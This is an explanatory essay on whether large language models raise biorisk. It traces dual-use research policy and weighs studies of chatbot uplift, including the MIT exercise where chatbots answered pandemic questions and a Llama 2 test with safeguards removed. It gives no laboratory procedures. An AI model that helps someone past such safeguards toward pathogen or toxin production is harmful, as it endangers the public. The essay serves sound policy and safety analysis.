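# Large language models and biorisk: the bioethics debate over generative AI and pathogen knowledge

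## How bioethics came to treat some knowledge as dangerous

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Since 2023, bioethicists, biosecurity researchers and AI developers have argued over whether LLMs increase biorisk, the risk of serious harm from biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. They are mainly concerned with deliberate harm. Some think LLMs make it easier to cause serious harm for people who could not otherwise do much damage. Others answer that the relevant knowledge was already public. Still others doubt that a lack of information ever held attackers back, because working with pathogens takes practical skill and materials that text cannot supply.

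Most of the concepts in this debate are older than large language models. Biologists, ethicists and US officials developed them over several decades of disputes about which experiments to run and which results to publish.

### Two meanings of dual use

In export control and arms policy, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. A rocket that can launch a satellite can be modified to carry a warhead, so governments keep lists of such goods and license their sale abroad.

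Bioethicists usually call research "dual use" when the same work could bring large benefits and also serious harm, whoever uses it and whether or not a military is involved. For example, a study of how a virus spreads might help public health agencies prepare for a pandemic and might also help a terrorist group cause one.

Taken literally, this second meaning covers almost everything in biology. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, pointed out that the skills and equipment for making a biological weapon are largely the ones that medicine and agriculture need, so nobody can close off access to them. A test based on whether someone could conceivably misuse a piece of knowledge would flag even an undergraduate microbiology course. It would also make researchers responsible for any misuse of their work, although few people blame the maker of a kitchen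 knife for a stabbing. A workable standard must also account for how large the harm could be, how foreseeable it is, and how directly the research leads to it. Much of the history that follows consists of attempts to put those criteria in writing.

### From accidents to misuse

In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The following February scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that approach into guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them after nearly 50 years.

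The Asilomar conference, which people still cite as the model of scientists restraining themselves, was about accidents. Participants worried that an altered organism might escape from a laboratory, and the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

Misuse became a prominent concern in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Government statements suggested that the sender was probably a US-based microbiologist. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, this raised doubts about both the security of dangerous agents and the trustworthiness of the scientists who worked with them. Congress responded with laws about materials, which required laboratories to register certain pathogens and secure them physically, and barred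 some categories of people from possessing them.

Those laws did little about knowledge. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, took up that problem through a committee under Gerald Fink, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits it with introducing the phrase "dual use dilemma". The committee distinguished two dangers. Someone might steal a pathogen from a laboratory, or someone might use published results and techniques to create a new one. Existing rules addressed theft and accidents. The committee found that no body anywhere had the authority or the duty to ask, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

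The committee proposed review for seven classes of experiment, broadly those that would make vaccines ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to drugs, make it more harmful, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help turn an agent into a weapon. Local biosafety committees would review plans first and refer hard cases to a national committee. Early review made sense because researchers have often shared a manuscript's contents at conferences and with colleagues before it reaches a journal.

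The National Academies committee was much more cautious about restricting publication. It recognised that removing details from a methods section breaks the norm that other scientists can check a result, but that including them might help a weapons programme. It favoured voluntary review by scientists and journals, because it thought vague restrictions on "sensitive" information would scare researchers away from biodefence. The committee judged that risk significantly greater, "at present", than the risk of inadvertently publishing something dangerous. It said the government should use formal classification where it needed secrecy.

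In the report, the committee also held that biologists have an "affirmative moral duty to avoid contributing to the advancement of biowarfare or bioterrorism", a claim that later writers on dual use have had to accept or dispute. The committee limited this duty to reasonable steps, since no scientist can guarantee that a finding will never help an attacker.

### The advisory board and the 1918 virus

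In March 2004 the US Department of Health and Human Services acted on one of the Fink recommendations by chartering the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board has up to 25 voting members with expertise in fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, and according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page it takes up questions at the government's request. Shea's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007), written for the US Congress, lists among its duties drawing up criteria for identifying dual-use research and advising on how to communicate it. The board's role is advisory, so it cannot stop an experiment or the publication of a paper.

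The board's first test came within months of its first meeting. Researchers had reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, and *Science* was about to publish the work. The health secretary consulted the board. Shea reports that members unanimously agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and asked only that an editorial on the biosecurity implications accompany the article. The paper appeared in October 2005. The researchers had added a statement in a late revision that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health, which some critics took as a sign that the justification had come after the experiment.

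In 2007 the board defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that reviewers can reasonably expect, given what they know at the time, to yield findings, materials or methods that "could be directly misapplied by others" to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, the environment or materiel (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). This wording narrows the loose idea of dual use in two ways. Reviewers must be able to foresee the misuse from what they already know, and the path from result to harm must be direct. A later version, which Gronvall quotes, also requires the threat to be significant, with broad potential consequences.

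The definition is still hard to apply. Gronvall observed that without unusual insight into the minds and plans of attackers, it is difficult to tell how they might misuse a particular finding. The definition also only identifies research that deserves a closer look, and provides no method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

### The H5N1 dispute

That gap became the subject of a public dispute in late 2011. H5N1 avian influenza had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. One team had submitted its paper to *Science* and the other to *Nature*.

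US officials asked the NSABB for advice, and the board recommended that the journals publish only after removing details that could enable misuse. The 2013 ethics paper *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request to remove details unprecedented in scientific research and describes the fear behind it, that the knowledge might allow someone to build a virus deadlier than that of 1918. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that members thought the possible harms of publication outweighed the benefits, and that they did not intend to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. Philosophers call this kind of risk an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it.

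Scientists disagreed over whether to redact the papers or publish them in full. In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this type of work, but the pause lasted a year.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself and supported full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, according to Epstein. Both teams had revised their manuscripts in the meantime. The board concluded that the new versions would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing which mutations mattered could help health agencies watch for them in wild viruses. The same board had been unanimous about the 1918 virus, yet it changed its position on the H5N1 work and then divided over one of the papers. This suggests that its answer depended heavily on how members read a particular text and imagined its readers, though it doesn't make the exercise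 worthless.

### What became of the category

Shortly after the March meeting, the US government issued a DURC policy for research it funded. Reviewers first asked whether a project used one of 15 listed agents, then whether it was likely to produce one of seven listed effects, and finally whether it met the definition of DURC. Epstein notes that reviewers would have caught the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage if the policy had existed then.

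Attention then returned to accidents. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Strictly, the term covers any work that gives an organism a new or enhanced property, and much of that work is harmless. In public debate it came to mean making pathogens more dangerous, and people often used it to mean different things. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, clashed over whether NIH had funded such research in Wuhan. Epstein attributes that dispute to their different definitions. Imperiale and Casadevall had already complained in 2015 that the concept of dual use had failed in its main purpose, which was to identify research that needs extra scrutiny.

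Meanwhile, government rules were adopting the language of medical ethics. White House guidance from 2017 required projects that create enhanced pandemic pathogens to be "ethically justifiable", and named non-maleficence, beneficence, justice and respect for persons among the values to consider, alongside scientific freedom and responsible stewardship. Academic ethicists had taken up the subject too. In *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics*, Kurtoğlu, Yıldız and Arda (2024) reviewed 58 theoretical papers from 2005 to 2020 and sorted the debates into five themes. One theme was knowledge, including who should have it, how it should circulate, and what to do when it is dual use.

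US policy has since become much stricter about experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier DURC and pandemic-pathogen policies in July 2026. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and its list of prohibited outcomes includes reconstituting an extinct agent if serious harm to society could follow. That would probably cover the 1918 reconstruction, which the NSABB approved without a dissenting vote. Research that could produce a listed outcome needs independent review before funding, and NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects already flagged on hold until the agency has set its own requirements. Like its predecessors, the policy governs research through federal funding. It strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money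 to follow similar procedures.

### Language models reach the bioethics journals

All of these rules assume that the dangerous thing is an experiment or a paper, but an LLM is neither. During training it learns statistical patterns by predicting pieces of text, and it uses those patterns to compose new answers. Skorburg, Kupferschmidt and Taylor (2023), in *"Large Language Models" Do Much More than Just Language*, stress that one model can handle many tasks that nobody anticipated when training it. The underlying method can also work with images, audio and computer code, because it turns its inputs into lists of numbers.

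Biological design tools differ from LLMs, although discussions of "AI and biology" often conflate them. Developers train design tools on biological data such as protein or gene sequences, and the tools typically produce a prediction about a molecule or a design for one. Their users are mostly specialists who know what to ask for and can judge the results, whereas an LLM will explain a textbook chapter to anyone who can type a question. People therefore mostly fear that LLMs could give more of the public access to what experts already know, and that design tools could help experts go beyond it. The distinction is not sharp, since an LLM can operate other software, and Skorburg and colleagues mention in passing that researchers had raised the possibility of generating protein structures from text prompts.

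OpenAI's release of the LLM-based chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 quickly drew bioethicists to the subject. The *American Journal of Bioethics* invited I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, to write about it. Cohen posted a draft in April 2023, and the journal published the article that October with a large set of short commentaries. In *What Should ChatGPT Mean for Bioethics?*, Cohen (2023) argued that many of the issues were familiar from earlier medical AI: who owns data, whether patients consent to its use, bias and privacy. Cohen described others as "new-ish", such as the right to know that one is talking to a machine, medical deepfakes, and the concentration of the technology in a few companies. Cohen also listed benefits, including the democratisation of knowledge and the empowerment of patients. One commentary in the same issue, on biorisk, treated easier access to knowledge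 as part of the danger.

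## The case that language models lower the barrier

In *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, a commentary of only a few pages, the philosophers D’Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin (2023) argued that AI tools make it more likely that someone will produce a dangerous biological or chemical agent, and could also make the consequences worse. Many biosecurity researchers held some version of this view in 2023, and many still do. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a more recent policy report from the Belfer Center, describes "barrier reduction" as the most immediate misuse risk.

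The evidence in the commentary is out of date. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model when the three philosophers wrote, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Experiments from 2023 can still help explain how the argument works and where it was weak, but they don't measure how much a current model would help anyone or how well current safeguards hold.

### The argument in steps

The authors made their case in ordinary prose. As a list of premises it looks like this:

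1. Two main barriers have kept people from making dangerous agents in a laboratory: the technical competence that synthesising DNA demands, and the security measures that flag dangerous material.
2. Specialist AI tools show promise at designing new variants of known pathogens that existing screening may miss, and future tools will probably help to find entirely new agents.
3. LLMs give their users personalised expert guidance, which makes the competence barrier easier to get over.
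4. AI assistants will improve, so the competence barrier will keep shrinking and may eventually come to nothing.
5. LLMs make it easier to flood the public with false information during a health emergency, which would add to the harm.

Conclusion: AI tools increase both the risk that someone deploys a harmful agent and the damage that would follow.

Companies that make DNA to order do most of the screening mentioned in the first two premises. Many compare each order with sequences from known dangerous agents before filling it.

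An attacker has to get past both barriers, so the risk depends heavily on whether both fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one would-be attacker in a hundred has the necessary competence and that one in ten would get past screening. If the two are independent, one in a thousand gets past both. If chatbots make competence ten times as common, the figure rises to one in a hundred, and if screening then fails completely, it rises to one in ten. But if screening stopped every attacker, the figure would be zero no matter how much a chatbot could explain. The premise about specialist tools therefore supports the premise about chatbots, even though it concerns different software and users.

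The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the barriers are holding back people who want to cause this kind of harm. The authors write of "bad actors" without estimating how many there are. The number is probably small, but defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't have to be large, because a single successful release of a pandemic agent could kill millions of people.

### Evidence from specialist tools

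The authors cite Madani, Krause and colleagues (2023), *Large language models generate functional protein sequences across diverse families*, for the claim about screening. The title is confusing in this context because most people in this debate would call the model, ProGen, a biological design tool. ProGen learned from 280 million protein sequences and predicts the next amino acid in a protein much as a chatbot's model predicts the next piece of text, but it can't answer a question in English.

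Madani and colleagues used ProGen to generate artificial lysozymes, enzymes that attack bacteria, and produced a sample of them in the laboratory. Of 90 artificial enzymes they tested for activity, 66 worked, compared with 53 of 90 natural ones. Some worked even though less than half of their sequence matched any known protein. Screening that looks for resemblance to known hazards could therefore miss a harmful protein that doesn't resemble any of them.

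The researchers did not try to make a pathogen or test any screening system. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, took the threat to screening seriously but observed that design tools could so far create only proteins with relatively simple, single functions. A virus depends on many parts working together. In 2023, the premise was therefore an extrapolation from a success in enzyme design.

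D'Alessandro and colleagues think the situation may be even worse with chemical weapons, because making a dangerous chemical takes somewhat less equipment and skill than working with viruses. Their example is a 2022 article by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins, which people often cite in discussions of chatbots.

The work behind the article began when the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Ekins, the company's chief executive, later presented slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduce part of the article, including the team's admission that the thought "had never previously struck us".

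The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally penalizes those likely to be toxic. For the demonstration, the team rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported that the team made none of them. The published article left out details of the approach.

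MegaSyn is a model trained on a database of molecules and their biological effects, not an LLM. D'Alessandro and colleagues write that the researchers found they could easily "prompt" it to invent toxic compounds, which makes it sound like a chatbot. The people who redirected it were the company's own scientists, not novices. The demonstration also concerned chemicals, which cannot reproduce or spread from person to person as a virus can.

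The finding supports a narrower claim. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of cancer drug research, describes it as showing how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, and notes that nobody tested whether the new structures were toxic. Outside experts disagreed about how much the finding mattered. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of weapons. Both may be right, because a long list of candidates would save time for a group that can already make and test chemicals but would do little for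 anyone who can't.

### The step-ladder and the home-made gun

D'Alessandro and colleagues accept that designing DNA on a computer is different from producing a working virus, and their argument about chatbots concerns the second step. They compare an LLM to a step-ladder, which leaves the barrier as high as before but makes it easier to get over. The ladder gets taller as AI assistants improve.

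Long before chatbots, people were predicting that laboratory skill would become unnecessary. In the early 2000s, promoters of synthetic biology promised to package complicated biology so that people could use it without understanding how it worked. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) traces how that promise and the fear of bioterrorism after 2001 reinforced each other, with some security writing drawing directly on the promoters' claims about their field. This history is a reason to be wary of the step-ladder forecast, but it doesn't refute it, because a chatbot that answers follow-up questions is a different kind of aid from a standardised piece of DNA.

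One argument that the know-how barrier might disappear altogether is that the knowledge needed to build a working gun at home now fits on a wiki page. The comparison does show that instructions can sometimes replace a skill that once took training.

Metal gun parts behave predictably, though, while living organisms evolve and are sensitive to how people handle them. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, weapons developers therefore face a long process of trial and error, and acquiring the skill to handle pathogens is harder than obtaining materials. An amateur gunmaker might learn nearly everything that matters from a page of text, but it is much less clear that someone working with a virus could do so from any text.

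The analogy also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, because gun-making instructions reached the public without LLMs. Biologists have published detailed methods for decades, and home-made pathogens have not appeared. A sceptic could take this as evidence that ordinary web pages already provide whatever help text can give.

The best reply is probably that nobody has written the equivalent page for pathogens. The relevant material is scattered across papers that specialists wrote for each other, and an LLM might be able to assemble it and explain it to a beginner. That would make the LLM more useful than the papers it was trained on. But the gun example provides no evidence that LLMs can assemble and explain this material.

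### What an LLM does that a search engine does not

Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, distinguishes LLMs, which could widen access, from design tools, which could extend what experts can do. He also warns that combining the two might put those extended capabilities within reach of more people.

A search engine gives its user a list of documents, and the user has to find the useful ones, understand them and work out how they fit together. Sandbrink noted that an LLM can combine knowledge from many sources in a single answer, adapt that answer to a non-expert, and bring up factors that the user did not know to ask about. This last ability may matter most for the argument, since a search engine is only useful to people who can already put their question into words, and beginners often don't know what to ask.

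Sandbrink's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. The cult's lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, but one hypothesis is that the cult failed because this scientist misunderstood something basic about the agent it was trying to use. When Sandbrink asked ChatGPT about this in June 2023, it readily explained the point. Someone with that misunderstanding would have had no reason to search for the correction, but a chatbot might have supplied it unasked.

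This is plausible, but nobody can test whether a chatbot would have changed the outcome, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons. In a separate attempt, the same scientist had the relevant written instructions and still could not make the procedure work. Sandbrink suggests that an AI assistant might have helped with troubleshooting, but the episode also shows that written instructions are not always enough, even for a trained scientist.

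Much therefore depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Sandbrink expects AI to affect some kinds of it more than others:

- "Somatic" knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory involved in using a pipette. A chatbot would leave it largely untouched, although laboratory robots might eventually make it less necessary.
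- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could write down but usually don't. An assistant that tailors its instructions might supply some of it.
- "Communal" knowledge is spread among specialists in different fields. An LLM can draw on many fields at once, so it might partly replace a team.

Replacing a team with AI would matter because large groups are hard to coordinate in secret. Sandbrink notes that this difficulty limited the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, and thinks that AI systems able to do scientific work with little human input could ease it. AI might also motivate more people to attempt a difficult project by making it look achievable. More attempts would raise the chance that one succeeds, even if the assistant makes each attempt only slightly more likely to work.

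Sandbrink's article describes the risks as "still largely speculative" and leaves open whether the LLMs of 2023 taught people about dual-use topics any better than a search engine did. Sandbrink expected "hallucinations", the false statements that LLMs sometimes make up, to disappear as developers improved their systems, but they had not disappeared by the end of 2026. This matters particularly for novices, who are the least able to notice when an answer is wrong.

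### The MIT classroom exercise

The commentary's only direct evidence that chatbots help non-experts came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four people. Anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. Each group had an hour, one computer and access to several chatbots, including some running on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to find out whether the chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. The groups then reported what they had learned and how hard it had been to get answers, and the paper is based on those reports.

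The groups got answers to most of their questions and were refused only occasionally. *Science* ran a news story about the exercise, and many alarmed headlines followed. Before a summit on AI safety that November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

If a few groups of non-scientists get answers in an exercise like this, that is enough to disprove claims that chatbots will refuse such questions or that only a trained biologist would know what to ask. The safeguards on several popular chatbots clearly did not work reliably in the spring of 2023.

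The exercise cannot show how much the chatbots helped, because it had no control group working with search engines alone. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. About ten people took part, and they were not typical novices, because they had already heard experts discuss biorisk in the course. They did no laboratory work, so the exercise did not test whether anyone could have acted on the answers.

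Soice and colleagues were open about most of this. They called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said they had not kept detailed records or repeated the same prompts. They said they published because the results worried them enough to want the weakness fixed.

D'Alessandro and colleagues describe the exercise more dramatically, saying that students obtained "detailed walkthroughs" on planning and unleashing pandemics. Soice and colleagues wrote that the students had no time to go through a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, and that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the process of reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this limitation mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which agents could cause a pandemic, and less to the chatbots' own limits or safeguards. They warned that such agents would become widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly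 identified them.

Some people with more relevant expertise were also worried. Anthropic had hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours testing whether its chatbot Claude would produce harmful biological information. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's managing director, told Semafor that LLMs were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" in science (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*). His view deserves some weight because his team consisted of biologists who could judge the answers. But Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings, and an expert's surprise at a model's knowledge does not show what a novice could do with it.

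### Misinformation during an emergency

For their premise about misinformation, D'Alessandro and colleagues point to the damage that false claims did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they expect LLMs to make the problem considerably worse. An LLM can produce large amounts of text, imitate the style of popular social media posts and tailor messages to particular groups. They add that existing tools could not reliably recognise machine-written misinformation. Such misinformation could make a deliberate or natural outbreak harder to contain, though it would not make an attack more likely to succeed in the first place. Sandbrink mentions the same danger but sets it aside as less specific to biosecurity.

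Evidence about what LLMs can write bears more directly on this premise than on the others, because a false health claim can do damage as soon as people read it, while laboratory instructions can do harm only after someone manages to carry them out.

The early studies found real effects that were smaller than the commentary suggests. In *Synthetic Lies* (2023), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 to write COVID-19 misinformation modelled on human examples, then ran an existing detection system on both. According to Georgia Tech's *Misinformation Detection Models are Vulnerable to ChatGPT and Other LLMs*, the system missed 27 of 500 AI-written items and only two of the human-written ones. The relative drop in performance was large, but the system still caught about 95% of the AI-written items.

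Human readers showed a similar pattern. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge tweets on topics such as vaccines and climate change. On average, participants correctly identified 92% of false tweets by humans and 89% of false tweets by GPT-3, a difference the researchers called small. The difference was larger for accurate tweets. Participants recognised 84% of those by GPT-3 and 72% of those by humans, so public health agencies could also benefit from the model's fluency.

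GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, so these numbers are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that malicious actors can now produce personalised health misinformation at negligible cost. Menczer also argues that the institutions responsible for public health cannot see the harm, because no record of it exists outside the platforms. If so, researchers still can't say how much additional illness or death cheaper misinformation would cause in an emergency.

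### Which premises are findings and which are forecasts

Several parts of the argument were claims about the world in 2023 that could be checked. One was that competence and screening had been the main obstacles, which could be checked against past weapons programmes and present-day security. Madani and colleagues showed that a design tool could produce working enzymes unlike any in nature. The MIT exercise showed that chatbots of the time would answer many of non-scientists' questions, and the misinformation studies showed that GPT-3 could write convincing falsehoods.

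The most alarming claims D'Alessandro and colleagues made were forecasts. They predicted that design tools would produce dangerous agents that screening misses, and that AI assistants would keep lowering the know-how barrier, perhaps until it disappeared. They mostly worded their claims cautiously, using "likely" and "may eventually" at the crucial points, but readers can easily miss those qualifications when the same paragraph contains a striking result from a classroom.

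The central claim, that LLMs lower the competence barrier, is harder to classify. The authors stated it as a present fact, which makes it empirical, but the exercise they cited had no comparison group, so it could not establish the claim. Researchers have since run controlled studies. One of these, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that novices with LLMs did much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without them.

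The assistants have improved, as predicted. But the barrier may not have fallen at the same rate, because a model can become much better at answering biology questions while the person asking them remains a beginner in the lab. Even the Belfer Center report, which is plainly alarmed in tone, says that physical bottlenecks still matter, though it says they are weakening.

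## The case that the knowledge was already public

LLMs learned about pathogens from papers, textbooks and websites. A chatbot may therefore answer an alarming question correctly without telling the person asking anything they couldn't have found in a library. On this view, people who worry about chatbots should measure how much an LLM adds to what people could already find, rather than what it will say.

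The argument assumes only that anyone determined enough to attempt a biological attack would also be determined enough to read, not that every relevant fact is easy to find online. Such a person has months or years, and can buy textbooks or enrol in a microbiology course. If that is right, removing the material from chatbots while leaving it in libraries would deprive many students and researchers of a good tutor but only delay an attacker.

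### Following the footnotes

In *Propaganda or Science*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, a writer using the name 1a3orn looked for evidence against this view in one policy paper. The paper, from a research organisation called the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. 1a3orn checked whether each source it cited on biorisk showed that LLMs could tell people things they couldn't easily learn elsewhere.

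Most of the sources did not address that question. The policy paper cited OpenAI's documentation for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but those compounds were already "publicly available online". Sandbrink's article left open how language models compare with search engines. The MIT classroom exercise, which several other policy documents also cited, had no comparison group. 1a3orn ran a handful of Google searches and reported that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material from the exercise. Those searches are not a control group either, because someone who has just read the chatbots' answers knows what to search for.

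The most serious evidence came from Anthropic. In a summary of its tests with biosecurity experts, the company said that LLMs without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, though the effect was "likely small today". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Congress that some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that AI systems could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". If Amodei was right, not all of the knowledge was already public. But Anthropic had not released the data, and 1a3orn pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had spent comparable time searching the internet.

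Another study appeared while 1a3orn was writing. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave 17 people one to three hours to find out whether someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards intact and one without, and could search the web for papers the models suggested. The version with safeguards almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the other nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close.

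The study compared two chatbots and had no group working from the internet alone. It could show that safeguards affect what a chatbot will tell people, but not that either chatbot was better than a search engine. The researchers acknowledged that published sources contained enough information to work out several routes, so the knowledge was public at least to experts. They had also given the unguarded model extra training on published virology papers, which led critics to ask why anyone should blame the model and not the papers. In a revised version, the researchers said the extra training made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn objected that the revision described no experiment to support this.

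1a3orn also suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded much of this research, might have been paying for conclusions it already wanted. This part of the essay is weaker. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one reader noted that the foundation had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to bioweapons. Another quoted a footnote in the policy paper stating that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have given more attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the policy proposals were meant to take effect soon.

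There was little disagreement on the narrower point about evidence. One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biorisk literature it had cited. An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where several of Gopal's co-authors worked, agreed that none of the studies showed that current LLMs increased the risk, and wanted the Llama experiment repeated with a control group that had no LLM.

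In partial defence, the same employee said that people who work on biorisk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, so what they can show in public is weaker than what convinced them. But the employee admitted that secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because outsiders cannot tell when a researcher has misread a dangerous example. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the evidence and reasoning it does make public.

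### The missing baseline

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, examined the evidence more systematically, asking whether the theories of how AI might increase biorisk were sound and whether anyone had tested them properly. Four of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, companies that develop LLMs, and the others came mostly from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

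They found four studies of LLMs. The MIT exercise lacked a "critical baseline", their term for a comparison with what people could find without an LLM. The other three, by the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, included this comparison. The RAND and OpenAI studies found no statistically significant benefit from using an LLM as well as the internet, while Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving full details. Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Claude, was involved in all three, so they were not entirely independent.

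Peppin and colleagues concluded that the LLMs then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access. Their summary slightly overstates the evidence when it describes the increase as non-significant in every study with an internet comparison, because their table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

They also quoted the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reached a similar conclusion in January 2024 on the grounds that LLMs "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a good chemistry teacher helps students learn more without providing new information.

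The review also found that biological design tools were hard to use without expertise and unreliable even at some of the tasks their developers built them for. It recommends that researchers study the whole chain from a harmful idea to a release, pay more attention to models trained specifically for biology, and run tests with proper controls. Studies of design tools, too, should report what people could do with existing tools.

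The version that Peppin and colleagues published in June 2025 mentions newer systems. OpenAI had reported that its "deep research" system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed people on several biology benchmarks. Peppin and colleagues still described biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but they wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

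Their conclusion about LLMs has held up less well than their complaint about baselines. The models in the four studies date from 2023 and early 2024, and controlled trials with newer models have since found large benefits for novices on some computer-based tasks. The complaint still applies to any study without a comparison group.

### Counting what a model adds

The risk a model adds is usually called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk from deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani also co-wrote the biorisk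 review.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. An analyst specifies the threat, works out how much risk exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then provides evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues think much of the disagreement about open models arose because different studies covered different steps.

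For biological attacks, a simple version of the calculation is:

marginal risk = N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀

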